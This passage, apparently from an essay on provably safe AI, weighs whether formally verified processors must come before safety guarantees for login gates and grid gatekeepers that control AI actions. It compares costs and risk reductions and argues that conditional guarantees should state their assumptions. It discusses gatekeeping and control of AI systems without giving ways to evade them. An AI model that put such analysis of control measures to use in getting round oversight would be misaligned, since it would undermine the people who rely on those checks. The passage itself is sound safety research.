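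Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested a simpler test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would have a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. The supporter who took the bet later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Nobody seems to have tried to build such a lock, so this doesn't show that it is impossible. But a processor is far more complicated than a lock, so an operator may wait a very long time for a proof of its physical security.

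Partial hardware proofs are still useful against design errors. But what they leave out weakens the case for requiring them in any guarantee, because the guarantee would still depend on unproved assumptions about how the hardware physically behaves.

### What the requirement would delay

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance each year of breaking into an ordinary server. Verified software would lower this to 3%, and a verified processor, available in five years, would lower it to 2%. An operator who waits for the processor has a 67% chance of a break-in during those five years. One who installs the verified software now has a 14% chance, and can still buy the new processor when it arrives.

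Even the strongest supporters of provable safety see value in partial progress. Tegmark and Omohundro write that provable safety can already bring large gains in areas that are easy to specify, such as cybersecurity. Ammann's call likewise favours projects whose early stages are useful on their own.

This argument works better for the login gate than for the grid. The server is already exposed to attackers, so a partial guarantee reduces an existing risk. But a grid gatekeeper may be the reason the operator lets an AI control the batteries at all. If the operator takes that step too early because of a partial guarantee, the risk increases. Strict conditions before deployment are therefore more reasonable for the grid, although they should probably apply more to the specification and world model than to the processor.

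### Prove once, use many times

The best argument for investing early is that many guarantees can depend on one processor design. Ammann's call gives priority to targets that protect many other systems, including components lower in the computing stack. If every guarantee needs a new specification but can reuse the same hardware proof, the proof's cost per guarantee falls as more organisations use it.

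Suppose N organisations run different login-style gates on the same processor, each facing a strong attacker and already using the cheap protections. On the earlier assumptions, a hardware proof costs £1.2 million and lowers each gate's risk by 0.0013, while halving one gate's specification gap lowers its risk by 0.001. If the specification work costs £100,000 per gate, the hardware proof is the better buy when

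N × 0.0013 ÷ 1,200,000 > 0.001 ÷ 100,000

This holds for ten or more gates. If the specification work costs only £10,000 per gate, it takes 93.

But specifications can be reused too. If all the organisations use the same one-sentence specification, they need only one £100,000 review between them. N then cancels out of the comparison, and the review removes about nine times as much risk per pound as the hardware proof. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a library of safety specifications that developers could combine and adapt, which would extend this advantage to other tasks. Grid specifications are harder to share, but the grid's hardware gap under accidental failure is so small that more than 50,000 gatekeepers would have to split the proof's £1.2 million cost.

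The reuse argument is therefore strongest for a varied group of small digital gates under serious attack, such as the servers and login systems in Ammann's examples. But if the processor's proof leaves out a kind of attack, every gate that uses that processor has the same weakness. Manufacturers also keep replacing their designs, and each new design needs its own proof, though AI may be able to adapt much of the old one.

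### Three strengths of the demand

Requiring that hardware be verified first is the hardest position to defend. For the grid, work on the specification and world model removes far more risk. Even for the login gate, cheap protections and verified proof checkers should come first. Supporters can reply that hardware takes longer to change, and Goldhaber and Omohundro expect replacing insecure hardware to be a much larger project than replacing insecure software. But they also advise against large projects with today's tools, because a system that takes a team a year to build may soon take an AI an afternoon. It makes sense to start with work that AI can't speed up as much, such as measuring how real chips fail under attack, agreeing on which attackers a chip must resist, and planning to replace old machines, and to leave the proof until it takes less work.

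The case for verifying hardware eventually has much better support. As software proofs improve, attackers have more reason to target hardware, and the cost of hardware proofs is falling. Ammann's thesis follows roughly this order, with processor designs and firmware among the applications that could come after cybersecurity.

Whether developers should claim a guarantee without verified hardware depends on what they are guaranteeing. If they guarantee safety unconditionally, a verified processor isn't enough, because the specification or the physics could still be wrong. If the guarantee is conditional, they can honestly offer it before anyone has verified the hardware, as long as they state that they assume it is correct. *AI with Authority* has a useful rule that a theorem may rely on something unproved only if its statement names the assumption and classifies it as either a proof still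 owed or a matter for another discipline. For most gates today, the processor's design would be a proof still owed, and the physics of its memory would be a matter for another discipline.

Applicants to ARIA's programme similarly have to state their threat model, the level at which their proof applies and what it assumes without proof. A regulator could ask the same of anyone selling a guaranteed-safe system. The seller of a login gate could then promise that it is secure against attackers who can only send it messages, on the stated assumption that the processor follows its ISA and leaks no secrets. A promise of security against every possible attacker would be false even if the processor had been formally verified.
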